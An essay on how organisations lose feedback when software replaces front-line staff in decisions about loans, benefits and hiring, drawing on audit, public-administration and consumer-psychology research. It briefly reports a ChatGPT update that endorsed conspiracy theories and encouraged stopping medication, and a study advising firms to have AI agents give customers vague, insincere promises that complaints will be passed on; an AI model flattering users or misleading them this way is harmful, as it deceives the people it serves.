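# Monitoring gaps in organisations that use automated decision systems

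## What a monitoring gap is and the path feedback takes

A monitoring gap is the difference between what an organisation's managers and board need to know about its decisions and what reaches them. The term has a particular use in discussions of automated decision systems, which are software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, where staff used to decide. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, insurers to choose whom to cover and employers to sort job applicants.

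An imaginary lender's rules judge an applicant's income by the most recent month. A self-employed decorator applies in January after earning little in December, and the lender refuses her, although she earns plenty over the year to repay the loan. If a loan officer makes the decision, he tells her in person. She protests, and she may have a year's bank statements with her that could change his mind. If he has no power to reverse the decision, he has still seen the rule fail and may mention it to his manager, especially if she is the third such applicant that week. If software applies the same rule, the refusal arrives by email. She is just as angry, but no member of staff sees her reaction, and unless she finds somewhere to write to, the lender records only another declined application.

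The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, whether it built or bought the software. The decorator is the affected person. The front line is where the organisation deals with affected people, through staff or software. Feedback is any information that reaches the organisation about the effects of its decisions, including complaints, appeals, questions and distress that an officer can see.

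### Authority, control and the three lines of defence

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, starts with how a company delegates authority. The board sets strategy and broad policy and delegates to managers, who turn the strategy into objectives and detailed rules. Front-line staff apply the rules and use their discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. Any stage can fail: the strategy may be poor, the rules may serve it badly, and staff may ignore sound rules or use their discretion unwisely.

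Control, in this account, is the power to delegate and instruct. Monitoring is how managers and the board learn what the people below them are doing, so that they can use their control sensibly. A manager could use control to rewrite the lender's income rule, but would need monitoring to find out that the rule turns away good borrowers. Without that information, the manager will leave the rule alone, even with full power to change it.

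Boards depend on monitoring more than anyone else because they are furthest from an organisation's daily work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) notes in *The Three Lines Model* that board members often meet only a few times a year while holding other jobs, and cannot have first-hand knowledge of all that management does.

Organisations usually divide the work of managing risk among three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit, which serves customers and manages the risks that arise in doing so. The second is a separate risk and compliance function, which advises on the rules and checks whether staff follow them and use their discretion reasonably. The third is internal audit, which reports directly to the board and gives it an independent view of what management has done. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) dropped the word "defence" in 2020, reasoning that auditors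 also advise and look ahead. Its current text, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 2026 and is written primarily for the board. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision kept the core structure.

The decorator's case shows that these checks have a limit even before an organisation introduces any software. A compliance officer who asks whether staff followed the income rule will find that they did, but the rule itself is at fault. The people best placed to notice this are the applicants the rule hurts and whoever deals with them directly.

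### What changes when software decides

According to Caetano and colleagues, when an organisation automates a decision, developers and software replace the front-line team. The developers translate management's objectives into code and data, and the software often learns its precise rules from that data. This creates control gaps because managers are used to giving instructions that staff complete with common sense, and software will not fill in what they leave out. Developers may also know little about lending and misread what management wants. The organisation also loses the discretion that staff exercised. A bank manager who sees an implausible income on a form will ask the applicant about it, but software makes that check only if someone has built it in or if, as Caetano and colleagues propose, the deployer lets people correct the data before a decision takes effect.

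Monitoring gaps open when an organisation automates its decisions. Managers and auditors may be unable to read rules that a machine has generated. The system may keep no record of its reasons that an auditor can understand, and an auditor cannot interview it. Managers may not understand what their developers tell them. The organisation also loses a kind of monitoring that no organisation chart would show. Staff monitor their own decisions as they talk to a customer, and adjust them where the rules allow. A system cannot do the same because it has only data about the customer, which is a crude approximation of the person.

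As part of this larger argument, Caetano and colleagues claim that when people make the decisions, those who suffer an unacceptable outcome will in many cases react immediately to the staff they are dealing with. Whoever monitors those staff, "if effective in that role", will then soon understand the problem and can correct it, they argue. Automated systems may be worse at receiving such reactions, and affected people may be less able or willing to give them, for instance because they doubt that the system will change in response.

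Caetano and colleagues hedge almost every part of that claim, and rightly, because they support it with reasoning and illustrative cases and do not measure how much feedback reaches managers under either arrangement. The case they set beside the claim concerns face recognition software that was less accurate for women and people of colour. Companies improved their products after researchers published the error rates, so the case is evidence for the effect of outside publicity but little evidence about what customers say to front-line staff. Other cases in the guide are more relevant, including Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by automated data-matching. The guide also cites Australia's Royal Commission into banking, which found errors in automated lending systems that lasted for a significant period. Even there, Caetano and colleagues say only that a purely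 human system *may* have caught equivalent errors sooner.

Organisations tend to monitor human decisions less strictly than they monitor important computer systems, often with a delay or from a small sample. A company that never measures the quality of its staff's decisions may not know how good those decisions are.

Feedback about software sometimes does reach the company that made it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how ChatGPT users complained online in April 2025 that an update had made it endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But this fault affected many users at once and made for striking posts. Dai and colleagues point out that other failures affect only a small share of users, in ways that would not make a popular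 tweet. A refused loan seems to me much more like these failures, because it is private and looks like any other refusal.

### Five steps from error to correction

Five things have to happen before the decorator's protest can change the lender's rule. She must notice that the refusal was an error. She must say so. The lender must hear her and record what she said. Someone must pass the record up to a person with authority over the rule. That person must then act on it.

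The sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divide the early part of this path into three steps in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. The first is naming, when a person recognises that an experience has injured her. Blaming follows when she holds somebody responsible, and claiming when she takes the grievance to them and asks for a remedy. They argue that potential claims are mostly lost early, because people do not see the injury, see it but blame nobody, or complain to friends but never to those responsible. They suspect that naming matters most, but admit that it is the hardest step to study, since asking people whether they have been harmed may change the answer.

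Loans make naming especially difficult. The decorator knows that the lender refused her, but she may well assume it had good reason. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) observe that people may be unable to tell whether their treatment was wrong until they can compare it with other people's. A lone applicant with an email has nobody to compare with.

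One bad experience does not establish a fault in the system, as Dai, Raji and colleagues stress in their work on individual reporting, but many similar ones may. Somebody therefore has to collect the reports, look for a pattern and decide in advance what pattern would call for action. A lender that settles each complaint separately may never learn that its income rule is at fault, even if it treats every complainant well.

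An organisation can also learn of an error and fail to fix it. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), errors in the formulas that Wells Fargo used to assess requests for easier mortgage terms overstated attorneys' fees from at least 2011 until April 2018. As a result, the bank made no offer to some borrowers who qualified. It became aware of the problem in late 2013, concluded that borrowers were not harmed, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked, and the errors ended the next month, more than four years after the bank learned of them. About 3,200 accounts had wrong outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The Bureau did not record whether a complaint or an internal check first exposed the error, so the case does not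 show whether software makes complaints less likely to be heard.

### How many reports arrive

A simple formula covers the steps before action:

expected reports = wrong decisions × share of people who complain × share of complaints recorded and passed up

The share who complain depends on how many people notice a problem and how many of those speak up. The last share depends on how many complaints are recorded and how many of those are passed upwards. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves, not to estimate real complaint rates. The lender decides 10,000 applications a month.

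| | Wrong refusals | Share who complain | Share recorded and passed up | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| Software decides | 200 | 2% | 25% | 1 |
| Software decides, larger fault | 2,000 | 2% | 25% | 10 |

In this example, staff bring only 10 of the 200 wrong refusals to a manager's attention. Those reports help only if they stand out from other complaints. Suppose managers also receive an average of 20 unrelated complaints a month. If those arrive at random, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, the square root of 20. The ten extra reports raise the expected total to 30, a little over two standard deviations above normal. Without the fault, the count would reach 30 in only about 2% of months. A manager who investigates whenever it does will therefore rarely waste her time, and she will catch the fault in roughly half the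 months it lasts.

With software the expected total is 21. Ordinary months reach 21 or more 44% of the time, and the total would reach the manager's threshold of 30 in only about 4% of months. Waiting helps only slowly, because the extra reports grow in proportion to the number of months while the random variation grows with the square root of that number. One extra report a month therefore needs 100 months to stand out as clearly as ten do in a single month, and by then the lender would have wrongly refused 20,000 people.

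The comparison assumes that unrelated complaints stay at 20 after the software is introduced. If they also fell to a tenth, the manager would see two in a normal month, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and one extra would still be easy to miss. A more serious objection is that counting complaints ignores their content. A single letter with a year's bank statements attached could expose the income rule at once if it reached someone who understood what it meant.

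To produce the ten reports that staff produced, the software would have to make 2,000 wrong refusals a month, a fifth of all applications. Automated errors can spread this far. Caetano and colleagues note that one person who keeps making mistakes can harm only a limited number of customers, while a single error in an automated process could instantly affect all of them. If 50 loan officers share the lender's applications equally, a careless one can mishandle at most 200 a month. A software fault affects every applicant who triggers it. If one in five has an irregular income, the income rule could cause 2,000 wrong refusals in its first month. A bad written rule can also spread through a human workforce, though officers who see it producing wrong decisions may make exceptions.

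So ten reports could mean 200 wrong refusals or 2,000, depending on how many people complain and how many complaints get through. An organisation cannot tell which from the reports alone. Dai, Gradu and colleagues have the same problem in a formal model of reporting, where the rates at which harmed and unharmed people report cannot be estimated directly from the reports.

A lender that doesn't know what share of its wrong refusals are reported can still compare groups. Suppose self-employed people make up 20% of its applicants but 35% of those who report, which is 1.75 times their share. If the lender can safely assume that they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per wrong refusal as applicants in general, then their rate of wrong refusal is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. In tests on mortgage decisions and reports of vaccine side effects, this method identified groups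 already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. However, the 1.25 is an assumption about how people behave, and the complaints cannot confirm it. To learn its true complaint rate, the lender must find out how many of its refusals were wrong, which means checking some that nobody complained about.

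## How human front-line staff pass feedback to managers

Staff who deal with people face to face often learn that a decision is going wrong while they are still making it. In a hypothetical benefits office, a claim lapses if the claimant has not handed in her payslips within 14 days. On the twentieth day, a school cleaner brings in her payslips and a letter from the hospital that discharged her that morning.

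The clerk tells the cleaner that her claim has lapsed, sees that she is close to tears, and asks why the payslips are late. Looking through them, the clerk notices that the cleaner has written her monthly pay in the box for weekly pay, which makes her appear to earn more than four times her real income. The clerk corrects the mistake, which the cleaner hadn't spotted and would never have complained about. The clerk can then quietly stamp the claim with an earlier date or ask her supervisor for an exception to the deadline. At lunch she mentions the case to a colleague, who had a claimant in hospital the month before, and they tell their supervisor that the deadline needs changing.

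Most of this helps the cleaner without informing the managers. The corrected pay figure looks like any other, and if the clerk back-dates the claim, the file will show that the payslips arrived on time. Only the conversation with the supervisor passes information up to management. A clerk who is good at protecting people from a bad rule may therefore help to keep it in place, since the people she helps have no reason to complain. Computerised records do not necessarily show this. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) cites a Dutch study of subsidies by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), in which the monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used.

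Talking over lunch can also help clerks notice a problem with a rule. If one claimant in 200 misses the deadline because of a hospital stay, the office receives 20 such claims a month, but each clerk sees one only every two months on average and could easily put it down to bad luck. Five clerks who eat together will see about five between them in that time, which gives them reason to suspect the deadline rule.

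### Discretion and the rules that staff really apply

In *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky calls police officers, teachers, social workers and others who deal with the public and decide how general rules apply to particular people "street-level bureaucrats". He argues that their decisions, their routines and the methods they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If he is right, the benefits office's policy on late payslips is whatever its 40 clerks do about them, and a manager who has only read the rule book does not know what that policy is.

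Lipsky describes a contradiction in these jobs. Staff are supposed to respond to each person's circumstances, but in practice they have to process people in bulk. His publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, summarises his argument as being that huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and inadequate resources push staff into practices such as rationing. A clerk with 100 claims a month has roughly an hour and a half for each. With 400, she has less than 25 minutes, and the easiest thing to drop is the question about why the payslips are late. If she doesn't ask it, the office will not learn about the hospital, even if the cleaner is in tears in front of her.

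What managers reward also affects what staff notice. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) cites Brodkin's finding that caseworkers' responsiveness to clients depended at least partly on pressure from management. She reports that American state agencies in the 1990s used incentives and demands that drew caseworkers' attention towards paperwork and documenting every step. Caseworkers still met their clients but had less reason to listen to them.

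### Adjusting before the decision or after it

In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) use Lipsky's account to explain why software makes mistakes that a person in the same position would avoid. They argue that a person can adjust before making a decision, while software can adjust only afterwards. The clerk recognises that the hospital case is unusual, considers what the deadline is for and works out where the line should fall before she decides. Her decision also informs how she treats the next similar case. Software applies a line already fixed by its training or programming, possibly with high confidence. That line moves only if somebody finds out that the decision was wrong and the developers then change the program or train it on new data. Until then, the software keeps applying the old line, sometimes in hundreds of thousands of decisions.

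Facebook's moderators had to work out a rule as they applied it. In 2008 mothers protested after the company acted against their breastfeeding photographs, and Facebook changed its ban on nudity to allow such pictures. Moderators then met cases that the new rule did not settle, such as a baby who was not feeding or an older child at the breast. They debated the rule's purpose and drew the line accordingly. The algorithms that Facebook later used to detect nudity could not debate the rule's purpose. But the example is also slight evidence against relying on human staff to get rules changed, because it took a public protest to change the original one.

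On YouTube, creators had to find the fault themselves. The company's software withheld advertising, and therefore income, from videos with words such as "transgender" in the title. When some creators removed the word and changed nothing else, the same videos earned money normally. A human reviewer who watched the videos might have made this test unnecessary. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that the system could receive corrective feedback only after it had acted, when creators appealed or attracted press attention.

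Alkhatib and Bernstein support their theory with cases and do not compare the error rates of people and software. They concede that officials have used discretion very badly, as when police in Boston took payments to go easy on organised crime. They also assume that software cannot adjust to a new case without new training or feedback, though they allow that this might change. That assumption was safer in 2019 than it is now. A language model can take account of a claimant's letter about her hospital stay before a decision takes effect, even if no programmer foresaw hospital stays. But unless someone builds a way to collect such cases, the organisation could make a better decision about her and still not learn from her case, because the model's handling of one letter will not alert a manager or change the deadline.

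### What differences between clerks reveal

People apply the same rule differently, so managers can learn from comparing them. Suppose each of the 40 clerks in the benefits office handles 100 claims a month, and a typical clerk rejects 20. If the supervisor assigns claims at random, chance gives that number a standard deviation of 4, so most clerks will reject between 12 and 28. If one clerk rejects 36, which is four standard deviations above the average, the supervisor has good reason to read her files, because chance would produce a figure that high among the 40 clerks in fewer than 1% of months.

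A supervisor who reviews a clerk's decisions may find that she is careless, or that she is the only one who enforces the 14-day deadline while her 39 colleagues let late claims through. In the second case, he should review the rule. Her colleagues' files can help him judge whether the late claims they accepted turned out to be valid. He would have no such claims to check if every clerk had enforced the deadline, or if software had applied it to everyone.

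Comparing clerks' decisions won't reveal a mistake that all the clerks make. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, recall that Dutch officials once gave female students smaller grants than men because they assumed that women could sew their own clothes. Officials shared this informal code, so a supervisor who compared one official with another could have missed it. Variation between officials also causes problems. Goldsmith and Yang observe that auditors find it harder to apply uniform checks when officials tailor their decisions to each case. A claimant's income may also depend on which clerk is free.

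A clerk's caseload limits the harm she can do before somebody notices. If she misreads a rule for six months, she mishandles at most 600 claims, while software that decides all the office's claims could mishandle up to 24,000 in the same period.

### When discretion moves to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that street-level bureaucrats had already disappeared from some large public agencies by the start of this century. System analysts and software designers had become the key actors in what the paper calls system-level bureaucracies. Bovens and Zouridis thought technology had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but they worried about how much discretion the designers now had and whether people with difficult cases would still get a fair hearing.

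Zouridis and colleagues described how Dutch agencies automated their decisions. In the 1960s and 1970s officials worked case by case and usually knew the applicant personally, and an immediate superior supervised the process or signed the decision. At first, computers only printed the letters. They gradually took over more of the work, until officials were mostly entering forms and checking results, and in the 1990s the agencies automated form entry too. By 2014 software was making 77% of decisions about child benefit, which had just under 2 million claimants, and about 90% of decisions on the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials still handled claims that the software could not process or had flagged as possible fraud, but they no longer saw ordinary claims.

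When an office automates its decisions, the system's designers decide in advance for every claimant whether, for example, a hospital letter excuses a late payslip, or they fail to consider the question. Zouridis and colleagues write that designers "never see an individual case". Managers in these agencies check production mainly by quantity, so a thousand wrong decisions made on time would not look like a problem to them. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines put a group of its software developers in a separate building, a walk away from the operation they were improving, to give them creative freedom. They may well have used that freedom productively, but they were unlikely to overhear motorists complaining about fines.

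Automation splits up the job of the counter clerk, who both listened to the public and made decisions. Giest and Klievink quote the three groups of staff whom Bovens and Zouridis expected to remain: those who design and manage the data processing, managers who control production, and those who deal with the public, such as help-desk workers and the lawyers who handle objections. A help-desk worker who hears that someone missed a deadline because they were in hospital has no say over the deadline, and the designer who does will not hear about the case unless someone passes it on. Some organisations also cut the number of staff who deal with the public. When Michigan's unemployment agency introduced an automated system to detect fraud, it let go roughly a third of these staff, and after criticism it had to create new posts to oversee the system and its data.

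Zouridis and colleagues draw on Jorna and Wagenaar's work to argue that information technology replaces personal contact between operational staff and the rest of the organisation with what they call artefacts, such as work instructions, reports and management information systems. When clerks talk to their supervisor, the supervisor can ask what kind of claimant misses deadlines. A monthly report may give the number of lapsed claims, but it won't show that some of those claimants were in hospital unless someone thought to include a field for that.

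With fewer staff looking at cases, the Dutch agencies relied on citizens to report errors and saw these reports as a way to improve the data. However, the procedure for changing a personal record did not always work well. In some systems, staff could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Other agencies might already have used the faulty record in their own decisions.

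Zouridis and colleagues credit automation with making the agencies faster and, in many respects, fairer, because the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect who gets a benefit. They limit their analysis to large agencies that make routine decisions, and make no claims about the police, schools or courts. They show convincingly, through their cases, that designers and managers lost sight of individual claimants, but did not measure whether the old offices, where officials had personal contact with claimants, found bad rules any sooner.

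### Where reports stop in human organisations

Clerks often have reasons not to tell their superiors about bad rules, so the old offices may not have found them sooner. Organisational silence is the usual term for employees keeping a known problem to themselves because they expect trouble for raising it or think nothing will change. The clerk who back-dated the cleaner's claim can hardly report the case without reporting herself. A colleague who has already complained twice about the deadline may not bother a third time. A supervisor whom head office judges by how many claims his team clears has little to gain from reporting that some of them were wrong.

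In the 1960s, the French sociologist Michel Crozier defined bureaucracy partly by an organisation's inability to correct its behaviour flexibly when it makes errors. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) retells two of his cases. A clerical agency in Paris had poor working conditions and low morale. Staff at the bottom could see what was wrong but had no authority to fix it, and strict national control prevented the agency from doing so. When service calls surged, the agency could respond only by enforcing its rules more strictly, which lowered morale further. In a state-owned industrial monopoly, only the maintenance staff understood the machines' faults and could repair them. They benefited from this because it gave them power over everyone else, and they could largely choose how and when to make repairs as long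 as they appeared to follow the rules.

Sometimes staff promise to pass a complaint on when they know nothing will come of it. Lan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling tricky complaints*, give the example of Dongqiudi, a Chinese football app whose users repeatedly asked for a night mode. Customer service staff knew the company did not intend to add one, but typically thanked users for the suggestion and said they would pass it on to the relevant team. Lan and colleagues write that companies often instruct employees to answer this way to avoid an open refusal and keep the customer.

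They then ran three experiments, with 820 participants, on how customers react to such answers. In the first, 306 people imagined asking an app's customer service why it had no night mode. Some received a vague promise to look into it for future versions, and others an explanation that technical constraints made it difficult in the short term. When the reply came from a human agent, participants were about equally willing to forgive the company, with average scores of 4.88 after the promise and 4.76 after the explanation. When it came from an AI agent, the average was 5.32 after the promise and only 4.08 after the explanation. A second experiment, in which 212 people imagined losing their old posts, produced a similar pattern. Lan and colleagues advise managers to have AI agents make the vague promises and people give the explanations.

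This advice is unwelcome for anyone who wants feedback, because a customer who believes the right team has her complaint has less reason to send it again. However, the experiments only tested forgiveness in imagined situations, so they do not show how often real staff make such promises or whether customers then give up. The Dongqiudi example shows that a polite conversation with a human can lead to no action, but one app is not enough to show how common this is.

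Even a clerk who means what she says may be several layers below anyone who can change the rule. If reports pass through four people and each passes on half of what they hear, one in sixteen reaches the top, and the benefits office's 20 hospital cases a month become about one. For half to get through, each person would have to pass on 84%. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats all reports as equal, although one supervisor with a folder of hospital letters might persuade a director. But because the losses multiply at each layer, a board can be badly informed even when staff at every level are fairly conscientious. Reports also lose detail on the way up, so the clerk's story about a hospital may reach a director as "deadline issues".

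A head office may receive few letters of complaint because its clerks are so good that claimants have no reason to write, or because claimants are exhausted and have given up. To find out which, it would have to ask clerks to record what claimants tell them, including problems the clerks fixed themselves, and promise not to punish them for any exceptions they had made.

Front-line staff seem to me most effective at the counter, where a clerk with enough time and discretion can correct a case before anyone needs to complain. Passing problems up to managers is much less dependable, because it relies on supervisors who want to hear about them and can act on them. An organisation that replaces its clerks with software loses the corrections made at the counter unless it builds something to replace them. How many useful reports it loses depends on how many its managers were getting before, which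 it can't know if nobody kept count.

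## Why people may say less when software decides

An imaginary hospital group uses software to sort applications for nursing jobs, and the software marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. One applicant spent 18 months caring for her father while keeping up her registration and training. Two days after applying, she receives a rejection email that thanks her for her interest and wishes her luck elsewhere.

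The hospital group will learn of its mistake from her only if she knows that it has made a decision about her, suspects that the decision was wrong, cares enough to object and expects an objection to change something. Losses multiply across these conditions, as they do when reports pass up a hierarchy. If 60% of wrongly rejected applicants meet the first condition, and 60% of those remaining meet each later one, about 13% will object. If software lowers each figure to 50%, only about 6% will. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how automation could halve the number of objections through a modest drop at each condition.

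### Knowing about a decision and suspecting a mistake

The nurse knows that the hospital group has turned her down, but some people never find out that software has made a decision about them. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues) cites research by Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) on gender discrimination by algorithms that display career advertisements. A woman who is not shown an advertisement cannot complain about missing it if she doesn't know it exists.

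Even the nurse has little reason to suspect a mistake. If the software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and 50 of those rejections are wrong, a rejected applicant who knows nothing else has a one in 18 chance of having been wrongly rejected. Like the decorator who was refused a loan, the nurse doesn't see the reasons or anyone else's results, and she may reasonably assume that better candidates applied. In some places the law entitles her to an explanation, if she knows to ask for one. A recruiter who telephoned her might have mentioned the gap in her CV, and she would have explained it. But many recruiters never telephone applicants, and if the hospital group's recruiters had always sent the same email, she has not lost a chance to explain the gap because of the software.

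People may also suspect software less because they think of it as objective. In the first of eight experiments by Bigman and colleagues, 230 people read about AeonTech, a fictional company that hired almost no women because their applications were rated low in screening. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had screened the applications, and others that an algorithm had. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the specialist's at 25. They also rated the algorithm as less discriminatory (80 against 89), although both had done the same thing. All the participants had just read that an audit had found discrimination. The nurse has no such audit, so a general belief that software is objective could influence her more.

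However, people often dislike the idea of software judging applicants at all. In a later experiment, before reading anything about discrimination, 458 participants rated how appropriate it was for the screener to do the job. The algorithm scored 57 and the specialist 73. An applicant who learns that software rejected her may therefore think the software impartial and still resent its use.

### How much outrage an algorithm provokes

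Bigman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people care less about discrimination when an algorithm is responsible. Moral outrage matters for feedback because, as research they cite shows, it leads people to punish unfair behaviour and act together against it. In their second experiment, 770 Americans read the AeonTech story and rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination. The ratings averaged 73 out of 100 when the human specialist was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was.

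The difference was 0.42 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who had read about the human would be more outraged than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the human, and this statistically accounted for the gap.

Bigman and colleagues found no clear difference in outrage in an initial sample of 240 people, so they registered a plan to recruit more and then did so. They did the same in a later experiment. Adding participants after an unclear result makes a false positive more likely, but they also report five replications, with differences in outrage between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to the general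 public.

Complaints tend to come from the angriest people, so a modest fall in average anger could remove a large share of complaints. Suppose the angriest 10% of those who face a human would complain. If anger follows a bell curve, lowering everyone's anger by 0.42 standard deviations leaves 4.5% above the same level. But opinions about the algorithm were more spread out in the experiment, and allowing for that raises the figure to about 7%. Both figures are rough, because the participants' scale stopped at 100 and the experiment did not test how angry people must be to complain.

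The effect becomes less certain when people are asked about the company, to which any complaint would go. The 458 participants who had rated the screener's suitability also rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning of the discrimination:

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 11 | 60 |
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 |

Outrage rose less in the algorithm group because those participants started out angrier, but the groups did not differ significantly at the end. In another experiment, 211 people compared two companies, and those who read about discrimination judged the company with the human screener slightly more harshly, at 60 against 54. The company that used an algorithm also got less credit when its screening favoured women.

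Knowing about AI did not make people more vigilant. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a human and their outrage at an algorithm. Yet the employees were about equally likely to want a public apology, an internal audit and more effort to hire women whether a human or an algorithm was to blame. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but for a company that audits only when someone demands it, what the employees wanted done may matter more than how angry they felt.

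Outrage also depended on who had written the software, though the nurse would rarely know this about the software that rejected her. When 783 North Americans imagined discrimination at Amazon, their outrage was 5.8 out of 7 both for a human and for an algorithm from a company known for treating women badly. It was 5.0 for an algorithm from a company known for treating women well.

Bigman and colleagues stress that they studied people whom the discrimination did not affect. Their final experiment recruited only men. The 225 participants rated a company's liability for intentional discrimination against women at 67 when a human had done the screening and at 49 when an algorithm had. The large British sample gives some reason to think that the people an algorithm harms may react differently. Men there were clearly less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a human, discriminated against women,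 while the difference among women was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. However, that analysis was exploratory, and the women in the sample had not themselves been rejected for a job by the software.

### Rejections and poor offers

People who imagine receiving bad news about themselves react much the same whether a person or software made the decision. Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, in *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), ran ten studies of how customers react to such decisions. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, where two of the researchers worked, participants applied for loans or memberships and learned that either an algorithm or an employee had decided. They reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a person. The difference was smaller after a rejection, which managers had not predicted. Penn Today's *How do customers feel about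 algorithms* goes further, reporting that customers were equally unhappy with rejections from either.

Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains the pattern in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*. People like to take credit for an acceptance, and it feels better when a person has chosen them. After a rejection, they protect their self-respect by blaming the decision-maker, and they can blame software as easily as they can blame an employee. If he is right, the nurse may be just as annoyed by the software as by a recruiter. She may also feel better once she has decided that the software is stupid, but that doesn't make her more likely to tell the hospital group.

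People seem to react differently to poor offers. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) compared reactions to offers from AI agents and from people. When an offer was worse than expected, participants were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from AI. The researchers attribute this to what people infer about intentions, since a salesperson who asks too much looks greedy and software does not. They concluded that AI may partly bypass consumers' resistance to unfavourable treatment. Garvey told the University of Kentucky that the work began with the idea of a "blind spot" that leads people to accept offers from AI that they would refuse from a human.

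Researchers at University College Dublin tested something similar with real money. According to TechRound, they offered participants a small sum, such as ten cents, to accept or reject, and found that people would take a worse deal from a machine than from a person. People in such games often turn down insulting offers out of principle, but refusing ten cents costs them little, so the result may not carry over to larger amounts.

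Someone who receives a poor offer can accept it or push back, whereas a rejected applicant has nothing to accept. If an insurer's software offers a policyholder £600 for £1,000 of damage, she may accept it even if she would have argued with a claims handler who made the same offer. The insurer would then count the claim as settled. An insurer that automates its offers could therefore receive fewer complaints about low ones, even if its rejected claimants were as angry as before.

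### Telling other people about a failure

Dissatisfied customers may also keep quiet among friends. Huang (2021), in *Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to imagine that a service had chosen something badly for them, such as a disastrous holiday in China. Some read that an employee had made the choices, and others that an AI system had made them using data about their past behaviour. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to criticise the company to others.

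| Failed service | Participants | After a human's failure | After an AI's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 123 | 6.18 | 5.41 |
| Investments | 115 | 4.93 | 4.21 |
| Meal plan | 117 | 4.83 | 4.27 |
| Holiday, second experiment | 100 | 5.20 | 4.37 |

The gaps are roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. In the second holiday experiment, Huang also measured people's dissatisfaction and how much they blamed the company, and found no significant difference between human and AI after a failure. A company that judged customers' satisfaction by what they told other people would overestimate how well the AI was doing.

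Huang proposes that people see an AI trained on their own habits as partly a reflection of themselves, so criticising its choices would be a little embarrassing. To test this, Huang told some participants in a third study that the AI had used other customers' data instead. After a failed holiday, these participants' willingness to criticise the company was 5.21, compared with 4.32 among those whose AI had used their own data. The 5.21 nearly matches the score after a human's failure in the previous experiment.

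A weakness of this explanation is that even people whose AI had used their own data rated their personal connection with it at only 2.45 out of 7 after it failed. If Huang is still right, the effect should be weak or absent for the hospital group's software, which does not imitate the nurse's tastes. It would matter more for, say, an automated pension adviser that chose investments by studying a customer's past decisions.

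### Whether an objection seems worth the trouble

The nurse could have answered a recruiter's question in one sentence. To answer the email, she must find an address that somebody reads and write a letter. Suppose the letter takes two hours and has a one in 50 chance of winning her an interview, while another job application takes just as long and has a one in ten chance. It would be sensible for her to send the application instead, even if she were certain that the software had made a mistake. Her letter might have helped every later applicant with a career gap, but she alone would have spent the time on it.

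Objecting seems more worthwhile when the person handling the complaint appears to have some discretion. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues base their account of failed services on the psychologists Lazarus and Folkman's (1984) theory of stress. According to this theory, people who feel able to influence a stressful situation try to solve the problem, while those who don't are more likely to escape it or manage their feelings about it. Kuanr and colleagues argue that customers expect to be able to put things right with a human agent, but tend to withdraw when dealing with a chatbot because they are unsure what they can achieve.

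Caetano and colleagues had similarly suggested that people might doubt whether an automated system would change in response to them. Neither account is direct evidence that people think complaining to software is futile. Kuanr and colleagues report that psychological distress helps explain why customers avoid a company after its chatbot fails, but a distressed customer could still believe that a complaint would work.

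Her belief may also be wrong in either case. The app users who asked for a night mode received polite promises from human staff who knew the company did not plan to add one. A company that uses software to decide might read every objection and change its rules each month, but still receive few objections because its customers assume nobody is listening.

### Leaving without complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman describes two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. Exit means leaving, usually for a competitor. Voice means protesting to the managers, their superiors or anyone who will listen. Both can prompt managers to act, but a customer who leaves without complaining has not told them what was wrong.

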